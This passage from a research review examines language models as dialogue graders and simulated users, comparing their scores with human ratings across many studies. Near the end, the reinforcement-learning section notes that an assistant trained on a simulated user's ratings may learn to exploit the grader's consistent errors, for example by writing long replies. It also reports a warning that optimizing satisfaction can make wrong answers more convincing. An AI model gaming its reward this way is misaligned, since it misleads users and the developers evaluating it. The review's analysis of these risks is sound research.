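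In G-Eval, the model assesses a text as an outsider, whereas a model that scores its own dialogue has just written half of the conversation and may still have instructions to act as the customer. Liu and colleagues did not test scores given by a participant in the conversation, but they warned that G-Eval may favour text written by language models. That bias would matter here because GPT-4 wrote both sides of the restaurant dialogues.

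Finally, the restaurant paper reports neither written steps nor probability weighting. This is probably the least serious difference, since dropping either one lowered GPT-4's agreement with human ratings on SummEval by less than 0.02. Liu and colleagues report no similar figure for moving from one reply to a whole dialogue, or from an outside grader to a participant, so their results don't show how much agreement is lost through those changes.

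### G-Eval's relatives

Several other methods from the same year also use a language model as the grader. GPTScore gives the model an instruction and scores the text by the probability the model assigns to it, assuming that good text is more probable, instead of having the model write a score. *LLM-Eval*, by Lin and Chen, scores several qualities of a conversational reply in a single call, so its format is closer than G-Eval's to that of the restaurant experiment. MT-Bench is a set of questions for chatbots, and its best-known results come from judging which of two answers is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong models agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. That percentage can't be compared with G-Eval's correlations, because choosing between two answers can be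 easy when one is much better, and a random choice would be right half the time.

### What newer tests have found

Later evidence supports the probability weighting. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had four models judge pairs of answers for which people's preferences were known. The weighted average was more accurate than the most likely judgement in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, without giving an explanation, weighting raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 84% to 88%. It raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, from 72.2% to 79.3%.

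Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of the pairs. In those ties, the weighted average favoured the right answer 72% of the time. Using a 99-point scale instead of a 9-point one did not reduce the share of ties, which was 20%.

Wang and colleagues' results on reasoning seem to contradict Chiang and Lee's. With weighted scores, the models did better without an explanation first in 30 of 40 comparisons. After an explanation, the probabilities clustered around one score. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's average standard deviation was 0.039 with an explanation and 0.103 without. But Wang and colleagues took the probabilities after a single explanation, whereas Chiang and Lee averaged 20 answers, each with its own explanation. Different explanations can lead to different scores, so the average still reflects the model's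 uncertainty. A developer who wants both explanations and weighted scores should therefore probably sample several complete answers.

The best scale is less clear. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest agreement with people on a scale from 0 to 5, and little effect from temperature. *JudgeMoE* tested six small open models on five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each scale was the best for at least one combination of model and dataset. On SummEval, the best single model reached 0.469 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 0.566 on a scale from 1 to 10. On Topical-Chat, the figures were 0.468 and 0.446. These seem to be correlations across all texts and criteria together, so they are not directly comparable with G-Eval's. Weighted scores beat single answers in most of these tests too.

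*Who can we trust?* (2026) had a group of open models compare Topical-Chat replies in pairs. Their combined ranking had an average correlation of 0.585 with people's rankings, almost the same as GPT-4's in 2023. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the group, reached about 0.51 alone.

The choice of human raters can matter more than the choice of model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) had 17 small open models rate the SummEval summaries, then used a statistical model to estimate each summary's quality after allowing for differences in how strictly the models rated. The estimates had a correlation of 0.371 with those from all eight human raters, three experts and five crowd workers. Keeping only the seven largest models raised the correlation to 0.408, and comparing those seven with the experts alone raised it to 0.688. A correlation with human ratings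 therefore means little unless we know who the raters were.

Other researchers have tried to improve on G-Eval by fitting the grader to human ratings. In an early attempt, Liu, Yang and colleagues' *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023), GPT-4 drafted definitions of the criteria from examples that people had scored, then revised the drafts whose scores best matched people's. With the resulting definitions, the grader reached 0.529 on SummEval using one answer per summary, slightly above the published 0.514 for G-Eval with 20 answers.

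G-Eval did much worse when tested on a real product. In *SLMEval*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) used G-Eval and other graders to rank the language models behind a to-do list app, which writes users a daily pep talk and recommends ways to organise their tasks. They then compared each grader's ranking with one based on 360 human comparisons per evaluation task.

| Grader | *ρ* for pep talks | *ρ* for recommendations |
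|---|---|---|
| G-Eval without probabilities | 0.41 | −0.55 |
| G-Eval with probabilities | 0.19 | −0.53 |
| SLMEval | 0.48 | 0.57 |

For recommendations, G-Eval tended to give higher scores to the models that people liked less. SLMEval, which uses a small Llama model, has an advantage because it corrects its scores with a sample of human preferences, while G-Eval had no human data from the app. The correlations also compare rankings of models rather than of individual messages, so each has only as many data points as there were models, and a few swaps in rank could change it a lot. Still, G-Eval's good results on news summaries clearly didn't carry over to these recommendations.

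*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds the grader automatically. The program has a language model propose criteria for a task, adds suitable measures from a collection of 48 existing ones, and uses regression to find the combination that best predicts people's ratings. It needs about 80 of these ratings. The paper doesn't compare the result with G-Eval, but it does compare it with a plain grader that received the same instructions as the human raters. The table gives Kendall's *τ* with two underlying models.

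| What people judged | Plain grader, Qwen-3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen-3-32B | Plain grader, GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.294 | 0.316 | 0.272 | 0.321 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.259 | 0.324 |
| Product descriptions | 0.272 | 0.382 | 0.161 | 0.334 |
| Code suggestions | 0.025 | 0.145 | 0.069 | 0.160 |
| Travel plans | 0.276 | 0.365 | 0.199 | −0.034 |

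AutoMetrics won nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was travel plans with GPT-4o-mini, where results varied widely between runs. For chatbot answers, the task closest to dialogue, the gain with Qwen was too small to be meaningful. None of the correlations reaches 0.4, though *τ* is usually lower than *ρ* for the same data.

Another option is to break a criterion into yes-or-no questions. In *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026), a checklist of these questions had the smallest errors on every criterion when a trained model combined the answers. Counting the yeses instead was worse than the baseline for coherence. As with *SLMEval* and *AutoMetrics*, the improvement depended on some human ratings to learn from.

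Most of these tests used small open models or models from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. But a newer model isn't necessarily a better grader. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) compared two OpenAI models with people on 128 checkpoints from AI agents' attempts to replicate social science studies. GPT-4o's grades had a correlation of 0.659 with people's grades, while the newer GPT-5's had a correlation of only 0.525. The correlation between the two models' grades was even lower, at 0.403, so a developer who upgrades the grader mid-project can't assume that the old and new scores measure the same thing.

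## What satisfaction, flexibility, accuracy and contradiction each measure

Improving the grader or its prompt doesn't help if the grader lacks the information a score depends on. The simulated user in the restaurant experiment had only the conversation and its brief (the description of the customer in its prompt). That is enough to score some of the four criteria but not others.

### Satisfaction

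A customer's satisfaction rating describes how the conversation felt to them. GPT-4 had no dinner to organise and didn't lose patience over five needless questions, so its satisfaction score is a prediction of what a customer in that situation would say. The prediction may be accurate, but nobody can tell from the dialogue alone whether a 4.7 was right. Checking it would require real people similar to the customer to rate the same assistant.

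People's ratings depend partly on things outside the dialogue. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people did three creative tasks, such as writing a job enquiry, with one of six GPT and Claude models. Each person first read a page about the model, which was accurate for a third of them, described a stronger model for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest. People who had read about a stronger model began with a higher opinion of theirs. The gap narrowed as people used the models but did not close.

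GPT-5 scored the work people produced. The scores depended on which model people had really used, and the description had no significant effect. But the quality of the work did not predict how people's opinions of the model changed. On two questionnaires, a one standard deviation increase in quality was associated with opinion changes of −0.01 and 0.11 standard deviations, neither significant. The corresponding figures for whether the model had met expectations were 0.47 and 0.50. GPT-5's scores correlated only loosely with human scores (about 0.30, the same as between the human raters), so noise may hide a small effect of quality, but it seems unlikely to hide one as large as the effect of expectations.

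The simulated customer's brief contains no expectations about the chatbot. A developer could add some, for example by writing that a friend warmly recommended the chatbot, but the model would still have to guess how much this matters to a real customer.

### Flexibility

Flexibility measures how the assistant behaves, and nearly everything needed to judge it is in the transcript. An outside reader can see whether the assistant responded to the customer's remarks or just moved on to the next question.

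Other researchers already have models grade similar qualities from finished dialogues. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), a set of tests for assistants that use software tools, includes an adaptability score for how well they handle clarifications, corrections and vague requests. *Large Language Models as Evaluators for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) has graders score recoverability, meaning how well a system corrects its mistakes after user feedback, from 0 to 4.

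The simulated user has the brief for the customer it plays, which an outside reader lacks. If the customer asks for "nothing too fancy", the brief may show whether he meant the price or the dress code, and therefore whether the assistant understood him. But a developer can give the brief to a separate grader, so this is a weak reason for having the simulated user do the scoring.

A bigger problem is that flexibility can only be measured if the assistant has an opportunity to show it. If the customer answers every question directly and never corrects anything, the grader must still give a score, and an assistant that rigidly follows a questionnaire could get a 5 for flexibility. Sato and colleagues reduced this problem by telling the simulated user to bring up other topics as well. To compare two assistants fairly, a developer would also need to check that both faced about the same number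 of such interruptions.

### Accuracy

In the restaurant experiment, accuracy means identifying the customer's needs. The simulated user can judge this with authority because the needs are in its brief, but its judgment isn't necessary, since a person or a program can compare the brief with what the assistant found out.

In *ToolTurns*, one dialogue starts with a user who has heard about a big game and wants to know when it is. The simulated user has four hidden details, "NBA", "Los Angeles", "Lakers" and "October", and reveals them when the assistant asks. Gholami and colleagues have a model judge whether the assistant fully resolved each request. The best of nine assistants resolved 69.6% of requests, but resolved all three in only 39.8% of dialogues. Ranking the assistants by dialogue quality, which includes adaptability, could give a very different order from ranking them by success.

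Chen and colleagues use a hidden answer that a program can check. The simulated user receives an item that a real person wanted, such as a film, and describes it without naming it. The recommender succeeds if it suggests that item within about five rounds. This test is objective, but it is strict because a different film counts as a failure even if the person would have liked it just as much.

Checking a list of needs is more forgiving. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits a user's goal into separate parts, such as booking a flight, adding a checked bag and preferring an aisle seat. After every turn, a model updates the status of each part. The researchers built this to monitor the simulated user, but the same list could be used to grade the assistant.

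The monitoring also matters because a need that the assistant missed may be one that the simulated user got wrong. The simulated users that Mehri and colleagues tested, all built on open models from 2024 and 2025, failed on 10% to 40% of the parts. A fair rule would blame the assistant if it never asked about a need or ignored the answer, but not if it asked and received an answer that conflicts with the brief.

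A single number for this kind of check is the F1 score. It combines precision (the share of the needs listed by the assistant that are correct) with recall (the share of the customer's real needs that the assistant listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both shares are high, so an assistant can't do well by listing every need it can think of or by naming only the one it is sure about.

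### When wrong answers seem right

Accuracy can also mean that the assistant's statements about the world are true, for example that the restaurant is quiet and open on Friday. Customers who are still in the chat can't know whether such statements are true, and they tend to believe what they read.

*Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, SIGDIAL conference, 2026) describes a study in which researchers hired 49 programmers to work with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. NFR stands for non-functional requirement, a condition on a whole program, such as keeping data secure. The programmers used Copilot to decide whether iTrust, a health records program, met 148 requirements from HIPAA, the US health privacy law. For each requirement, Copilot had to choose one of four levels, from "satisfied" to "denied", give its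 reasons and say where the relevant code was. Two experts had worked out the right answers independently and then settled their disagreements. After removing low-quality responses, the researchers had 34 dialogues with 406 turns in total.

| Copilot's answer | Accuracy against the experts | Programmers' average rating (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the code meets the requirement | F1 of 0.381 | 3.27 |
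| Reasons | BERTScore F1 of 0.520 | 3.31 |
| Location of the code | F1 of 0.203 | 3.34 |

A rating of 3 meant "agree", and the programmers agreed with between 91% and 94% of the answers. The code locations were the least accurate part by F1 but had the highest rating. In one case, the programmer strongly agreed with Copilot when it cited a file for resetting passwords, although the requirement concerned procedures for creating them.

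The accuracy score for the reasons, 0.520, is a BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, so it does not mean that 52% of the reasons were right. For the four levels, choosing "weakly satisfied" when the experts chose "satisfied" counts as entirely wrong. The study reports an F1 of 0.203 for code locations, but F1 can't be higher than the average of precision (0.151) and recall (0.142), about 0.147, even if all three are averaged over many requirements. Perhaps the researchers left some requirements out of one calculation. Even so, 0.203 is very low, and the gap between the programmers' confidence and Copilot's accuracy is too wide for these details to explain.

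The programmers also filled in a survey about their satisfaction with the conversation. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues used the PARADISE method from 1997 to narrow 21 possible predictors of satisfaction to three. Satisfaction was higher when Copilot's replies were shorter, when fewer of its turns provided information, and when it took the initiative more often. Task success was the last factor to drop out. With only 32 dialogues, that is weak evidence that success has no effect, and a new sample might well produce a different three. The researchers also warn developers not to train an assistant to maximise the resulting formula for satisfaction, since the assistant's wrong answers might just become more convincing.

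A simulated customer can judge better than these programmers whether the assistant understood him, provided his needs are in the brief, but he has no such advantage in judging whether the recommendation is true.

### Contradiction

Since this score is for pointing out the user's inconsistencies, the obvious measure is the share of them that the assistant raised.

Suppose the brief describes a customer who wants a quiet Italian restaurant for eight people on Friday, at no more than $40 each, with a vegetarian option. The brief also requires the simulated user to ask for a lively place later, without any sign of a change of mind. The customer first asks for a quiet Italian restaurant where his team can talk. The assistant asks for the party size, day and budget, and he answers correctly. He then adds that the place should be lively. The assistant says it understands, then recommends a lively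 trattoria with a table for eight on Friday, at about $35 each. He thanks it and leaves.

The ratings in this table are invented too, but a simulated user could easily give them to such a smooth conversation.

| Criterion | Rating by the simulated user | Check against the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 5 | Not possible |
| Flexibility | 5 | Not possible, though an outside reader could rate it |
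| Accuracy | 4 | 4 of 6 needs found and 1 wrong, so F1 is 0.73 |
| Contradiction | 4 | 0 of 1 raised |

The assistant acted on five needs, four of them correctly, so its precision is 4/5 and its recall 4/6. It got the atmosphere wrong and never asked about diets. Under the definition, the contradiction score should be 1, but a grader could easily give credit for responding to the customer's latest wish. That response also earned the 5 for flexibility, so the two criteria conflict here.

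Suppose the assistant had instead reminded him that he first wanted somewhere quiet, and asked which mattered more. He would have chosen quiet. The count would be 1 of 1, and F1 would rise to 0.91, with only the vegetarian option missing. His satisfaction might not rise, because he would have had to answer another question.

A customer who says "actually, let's go somewhere lively" has changed his mind, and the assistant should accept that rather than treat it as a contradiction. An assistant that challenged everything would catch every contradiction, so some dialogues should contain none, and the developer should count false alarms in them. Someone also has to confirm that the simulated user produced the planned contradiction and note any unplanned ones. When Mehri and colleagues read roughly 50 conversations, 23% of the simulated users' failures were contradictions of the brief. In one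 example, a user who was supposed to have no credit card details made some up.

A dialogue with one planted contradiction scores either 0% or 100%, so the count is useful only over many dialogues. If an assistant points out 120 of 200 planted contradictions, its share is 60%, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. It is hard to say what share would be normal, because Mehri and colleagues studied the simulated users' mistakes, not whether assistants noticed them, and the adaptability and recoverability ratings cover corrections in general.

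### The halo effect

All four invented ratings are a 4 or a 5, although the assistant recommended the wrong kind of restaurant. This would be an example of the halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every specific rating. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that army officers gave their men suspiciously similar ratings for intelligence, physique and character.

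Similar scores across criteria don't prove a halo effect. Two of Chen and colleagues' three graders ranked the same recommender first on all 12 criteria, from grammar to the novelty of its suggestions. That recommender ran on GPT-4o-mini, while its three rivals were older neural systems, so it may really have been better at nearly everything. To detect a halo effect, researchers need texts that are bad in only one respect.

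In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (NLG is natural language generation), Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) planted 18 kinds of flaw, one at a time, in each of 1,000 good summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and damaged versions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, with a separate prompt for each. The table shows how far the average score fell for three of the flaws.

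| Planted flaw | Grammar | Coherence | Simplicity | No contradiction of the source | No unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 | 3.41 |
| An extra, unsupported sentence | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 1.01 |

The unsupported sentence mainly affected the score it should have. But a false fact lowered a text's grammar score by 2.78 points, even though the grammar was fine. GPT-4 was better at noticing flaws relevant to a criterion but worse at ignoring irrelevant ones.

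Since each criterion had its own prompt, the model could not have copied its earlier scores. Hu and colleagues told it to consider only the criterion in question, but this helped only slightly and unreliably. Having it list the relevant problems first, or check its evaluation afterwards, didn't solve the problem either. Fuller definitions made the scores for different criteria less alike, but unrelated flaws still lowered them. The restaurant criteria have one-line definitions, so their scores may be especially prone to being lowered by unrelated flaws.

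*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed prompts also made graders more consistent on Topical-Chat, the set of conversational replies used to test G-Eval. Consistency was lowest for the understandability criterion. But a consistent grader can still show a halo effect, for example by always giving a pleasant dialogue four 5s.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared using a separate prompt for each criterion with using a single prompt for all of them in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They tested three recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on nine sets of texts that people had already graded. Accuracy differed significantly in only four of the 27 comparisons. The single prompt was about six points better for two of the models on essays by language learners. Separate prompts were about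 five points better for one model on answers to general questions, and for another on chatbot replies. Only the two essay results remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Four of the nine sets consisted of dialogues or single dialogue turns, and none of the 12 comparisons on them was significant. But the set of whole dialogues contained only 25 dialogues, too few to rule out a difference of several points.

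The human grades may also contain a halo effect, so these results don't show that the effect is harmless. In one of the sets, Rao and Callison-Burch found a correlation of 0.94 between people's grades for correctness and overall helpfulness. A grader that based both grades on its general impression would agree well with those people.

Separate prompts therefore seem to help less than one might expect, at least with accuracy. They are still a sensible precaution against anchoring. In the same comparison they required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. A developer who wants to check for a remaining halo could borrow Hu and colleagues' method and add spelling mistakes to the assistant's lines in a few finished dialogues. The customer may reasonably be less satisfied, but the accuracy and contradiction scores should stay the same.

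## How closely the scores agree with human ratings

No person rated the restaurant dialogues, so GPT-4's scores can't be compared with human ratings. A proper test needs people and a simulated user to talk to the same assistants and rate them on the same scale. Several groups of researchers have run similar tests, though not with the four restaurant criteria. Published correlations between models' scores and people's ratings of conversations range from about 0.1 to above 0.9. Much of that variation depends on whether the scores are for single dialogues or averages over many.

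### A model that asks for help and then grades it

*IQA-EVAL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of self-scoring. It first prompts a model to mimic a human who has to answer a multiple-choice question, such as why an electrical current travels faster through muscle than through fat. The model asks an assistant for help, one question at a time, until it can choose an answer. A new prompt then describes the same model as a "helpful and precise assistant" for checking the quality of responses, and the model rates the conversation from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and fluency. The model therefore scores its own dialogue, but no longer in the role of the user. The grading prompt also includes the correct answer, which a real user wouldn't have.

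The human ratings came from an earlier study, in which 331 people each had 11 conversations (3,641 in total) with one of three old OpenAI models. Li and colleagues report these Pearson correlations with the human ratings:

| Simulated user and grader | Helpfulness | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.652 | 0.591 | 0.613 |
| Claude | 0.640 | 0.552 | 0.551 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.621 | 0.523 | 0.510 |
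| GPT-3.5 with "expert" persona | 0.756 | 0.787 | 0.670 |
| GPT-3.5 with "critical thinker" persona | 0.711 | 0.624 | 0.634 |
| GPT-3.5 with "adaptability seeker" persona | 0.713 | 0.637 | 0.650 |
| GPT-3.5 with "clarity seeker" persona | 0.747 | 0.676 | 0.690 |

A persona is a short description of a kind of user, for example someone who picks up new concepts quickly. The researchers knew from a survey how many of the 331 people fitted each description, and they used the persona in the same share of runs. All four personas improved the correlations, but the improvement does not seem to depend heavily on matching the share. When the expert persona was used in 80% of runs, more than its share in the survey, the correlation for helpfulness was 0.680, still higher than the 0.621 without any persona. With a persona, the grading prompt also describes what this kind of user wants from an assistant,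 and this fuller description of good help may account for part of the gain.

The average scores agreed less closely with human ratings. People gave the three assistants 4.60, 3.84 and 3.52 for helpfulness, while GPT-4 gave them 3.67, 2.30 and 2.10. GPT-4 ranked the assistants in the same order as people did, but its scores were 0.9 to 1.5 points lower. GPT-3.5's averages (4.30, 3.87 and 3.93) were closer to people's, but it reversed the order of the bottom two assistants.

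Li and colleagues attribute GPT-4's low scores to inaccurate and repetitive replies from the assistants. Another likely reason is that GPT-4 needed little help. It chose the right answer for 67% to 87% of questions, depending on the assistant, compared with 48% to 69% for people. Users rate helpfulness relative to having no assistant, so a user who could have answered alone has little reason to give a 5. A simulated customer that knows far more than real customers could underrate an assistant for the same reason.

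Agreement was lower when the models graded the conversations that people had held. GPT-3.5's correlations were 0.306 for helpfulness and 0.424 for fluency, and Claude's were 0.287 and 0.281. This is hard to explain, because grading should be easier when the model reads the same conversation that the person rated. Li and colleagues suggest that models' ratings depend on different features of a conversation than people's do. But the two sets of correlations may also have been calculated over different units, such as single conversations in one and averages in the other, in which case they aren't comparable.

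### Simulated students and writers

Dou and colleagues made a more thorough comparison, which also shows how much the scores depend on the simulated user. They used 909 conversations between people and nine assistants, 450 about maths problems and 459 about documents. GPT-4o plays the user in new conversations with the same assistants. It then rates each conversation from 1 to 10 under a separate prompt, using the same criteria as the people. The researchers chose GPT-4o as the grader from five candidates because its ratings were among the closest to people's and it showed no sign of favouring its own assistant.

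GPT-4o first graded the human conversations. Its scores correlated with the human ratings at Spearman's *ρ* = 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing. GPT-4o was an outside grader here, since it wrote none of the user's messages.

The agreement was much lower when GPT-4o also played the user. With a plain prompt, the correlations were 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing when it was told to think before each message, and 0.55 and 0.26 when it wasn't. The grader was the same, so the drop must come from the conversations. Some of it is unavoidable, because even a second real person would have had a different conversation. But the users simulated with the plain prompt also behaved unlike people. In tutoring, their messages averaged 90 words, against 16 for people, and they politely set out all their reasoning, which makes a tutor's job easier.

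Dou and colleagues therefore gave the simulated user a profile of a real person. GPT-4o read that person's conversation and described what they knew or wanted, how they wrote and how they interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification. Profiles raised the correlation to as much as 0.77 for tutoring, using only the description of interaction style, and 0.70 for writing, using the full profile. The simulated students' messages shrank to 24 words.

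These improved figures may be somewhat optimistic, because each profile comes from the conversation whose rating the simulated user is supposed to reproduce. The profile includes how the person expressed emotions such as frustration or enthusiasm. People with a bad assistant were probably more frustrated, so the profile may contain a hint about the rating. A developer with a new assistant has no such conversations and must use profiles of people who used other assistants. Dou and colleagues did this when they later ranked 18 assistants, but they had no human ratings for most of those assistants to check the ranking.

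### From groups of dialogues to single ones

The correlations of 0.77 and 0.70 are for 27 groups of dialogues. Each group combines one of the nine assistants with one of three difficulty levels or document types, and contains about 16 or 17 conversations. Dou and colleagues also calculated Spearman's *ρ* for single dialogues and for the nine assistants' overall averages:

| Task and simulated user | Single dialogues | 27 groups | 9 assistants |
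|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, plain prompt | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Tutoring, with profile | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Writing, plain prompt | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Writing, with profile | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

For single dialogues, even the better simulated users' scores have rank correlations of only 0.36 and 0.33 with human ratings. A correlation of 0.36 means that people's ranking of the dialogues accounts for about 13% of the variation in the model's ranking.

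Averaging over dialogues can greatly raise the correlation between the model's scores and human ratings. Suppose that, in both, 20% of the variance comes from the group (the assistant and the kind of task) and 80% from the individual conversation. Suppose also that the scores and ratings match perfectly on differences between groups and are otherwise unrelated. The correlation for single dialogues is then 0.2. Averaging 17 dialogues from each group shrinks the variance from individual conversations from 80 to 80/17, or about 4.7, while the variance between groups stays at 20. The correlation rises to 20/(20 + 4.7), or about 0.81. A model's average scores could therefore agree closely with human ratings of groups even if its individual scores didn't indicate which of two conversations with the same assistant had gone better.

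When scores are averaged for each of the nine assistants, Spearman's *ρ* rises further for tutoring but falls to 0.37 for writing. It falls because people liked seven of the nine writing assistants almost equally, with average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82. The other two, both small Phi-3 models from Microsoft, averaged 7.45 and 5.92. If ratings for one assistant have a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an assumption), the difference between two averages of 51 ratings has a standard error of about 0.3. The largest gap among the seven is 0.37, so their order, which affects *ρ*, could easily change if other people rated them. Pearson's *r*, which also takes the size of the gaps into account, is 0.93 with the same simulated users, mostly because they too gave the Phi-3 models low scores.

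The ranking of 18 assistants has the same problem. Dou and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the simulated writer because it had agreed slightly better with people (0.74). Phi-3 Medium scored 5.57 out of 10, and the other 17 assistants all scored between 8.82 and 9.10. This is a ceiling effect, in which scores crowd together at the top of the scale and good assistants are hard to tell from very good ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, came second to last with 8.82, although it had come second of nine in the human ratings with 8.67. The gaps are too small for either rank to mean much.

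People's ratings were also close together, so a more accurate grader would not fully solve the problem. Asking a more specific question may help. When the grader rated the finished document instead of the interaction, the 18 averages ranged from 7.50 to 8.96. In tutoring, the share of problems the simulated student got right in the end ranged from 46% to 90%.

### Ratings given in role at every turn

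In both of these studies, the model stops playing the user before it gives a score. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model in role. After each assistant reply, the model writes a private evaluation before it writes the user's next message. The evaluation contains a first-person thought, a note on whether the assistant followed the instruction, a rating from 1 to 5, the user's reaction (critique, praise or neutral) and brief feedback. In one example, the assistant misunderstands a user who wants a browser extension. The simulated user privately rates the reply 2 and then writes "try something different", which doesn't reveal the rating.

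The researchers trained the model in three steps:

1. They started with WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and kept about 136,000 after removing duplicates, toxic content and languages other than English.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro read each conversation, including the user's next message, and worked out what the user had probably thought of the assistant's last reply. It wrote about 239,000 of these evaluations.
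3. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models of three sizes to write the evaluation first and the user's message second. The trained model therefore has to rate the reply before it knows how the user reacts.

Gemini, not the users themselves, estimated the ratings in the training data. Naous and colleagues first tested the models against Gemini's estimates for 4,000 conversations held out of training. They then used Dou and colleagues' 909 conversations, which have human ratings. The model rated every reply in a conversation, and the researchers compared its average rating with the person's single score. The table gives Spearman's *ρ* for models that were only prompted to act as the user and for trained models.

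| Model | Gemini's estimates, prompted | Gemini's estimates, trained | Human ratings, prompted | Human ratings, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.369 | 0.394 | 0.244 | 0.384 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.375 | 0.426 | 0.295 | 0.401 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.423 | 0.449 | 0.343 | 0.383 |

Training clearly helped the two smaller models predict human ratings. The largest model's gain of 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.019 to 0.100, so it may be due to chance. On tutoring alone, the largest model did slightly better without training (0.421 against 0.390).

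Larger trained models were no better at predicting human ratings than smaller ones. Three trained Qwen models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, all scored between 0.386 and 0.398. Something other than model size seems to limit the scores, possibly the quality of Gemini's estimates. Gemini's own result suggests this too. When it played the user without seeing the next message, its ratings correlated at only 0.490 with the estimates it made after seeing that message. Much of what an observer can learn about a user's opinion apparently comes from what the user does next.

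This test is only partly self-scoring, because real people wrote the user's messages. But its results for single dialogues are close to the 0.36 and 0.33 that Dou and colleagues found when GPT-4o held the conversations itself. Scoring in role doesn't seem to make the scores much better or worse, although the two studies used different models and no one has compared the two kinds of prompt directly on these data.

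### Using the ratings as a reward

Naous and colleagues also used the ratings to train an assistant by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out different responses and training makes the ones with a high reward more likely. The reward was the simulated user's average rating over a short conversation, instead of the usual score from a separate grader.

The assistant was a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers tested it on 1,024 WildBench tasks, each with a checklist of 10 to 12 requirements, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check which requirements the assistant had met.

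| Simulated user (Gemma 3 4B) | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| No further training of the assistant | None | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Separate grader | 39.8% |
| Prompted | The user's own ratings | 40.5% |
| Trained | Separate grader | 41.1% |
| Trained | The user's own ratings | 41.4% |

The differences between the four trained assistants are small, and the last two are too close to rank. But using the simulated user's own ratings took less than half the computation, because the separate grader was a larger model that had to read every reply.

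Ratings with a correlation of 0.4 or less with human ratings can still work as a reward because the training compares eight attempts at the same conversation and repeats this for many conversations, so random errors largely cancel out. Consistent errors remain, so if the simulated user always overrates long replies, the assistant learns to write them.

The test can't distinguish an assistant that people would like from one that has only learned to score well with Gemini, because Gemini wrote the evaluations used to train the simulated user and also graded the finished assistants. No people rated the results. The experiment is good evidence that a model's ratings of its own dialogues can replace a separate grader in training, but weak evidence that users would be more satisfied.

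### How much people disagree

The fair comparison for a correlation of 0.36, which sounds low, is with how well two people's ratings agree. A second person, like the simulated user, would have their own conversation with the assistant.

People who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant often gave ratings more than a point apart. For tutoring, Dou and colleagues had only 34 pairs of people who worked on the same problem with the same assistant, but the ratings differed by more than a point in 55.9% of those pairs. In 35.3% of the tutoring pairs, one person reached the right answer and the other did not. The tutor had been more useful to one person in each of these pairs, so they differed in more than how they used the scale.

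No simulated user can match both people in such a pair, so its correlation with human ratings of single dialogues must stay well below 1. The researchers report the disagreement in points and percentages, not as a correlation, so it is hard to say how close 0.36 is to the limit. A developer could find out by having two people use the same assistant for each of, say, 100 tasks and calculating the correlation between their ratings.

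### Readers are easier to predict than users

Agreement looks much better when the human raters read a finished dialogue instead of taking part in it. For *GAUGE*, three people rated 150 simulated customer service conversations for satisfaction. Claude Opus 4.8's ratings had a correlation of 0.846 with theirs, and GPT-5.5's had one of 0.827. The people's agreement with each other was 0.85, so the models did about as well as another reader. (The readers were no judges of success, though. The customer's task had failed in 57.5% of the dialogues they rated as satisfying, and in 57.3% of all 150.)

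*Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) also reports close agreement between models and human readers. The study is too small to add much, because it covered single replies from 20 dialogues and had two human raters, one of them an author.

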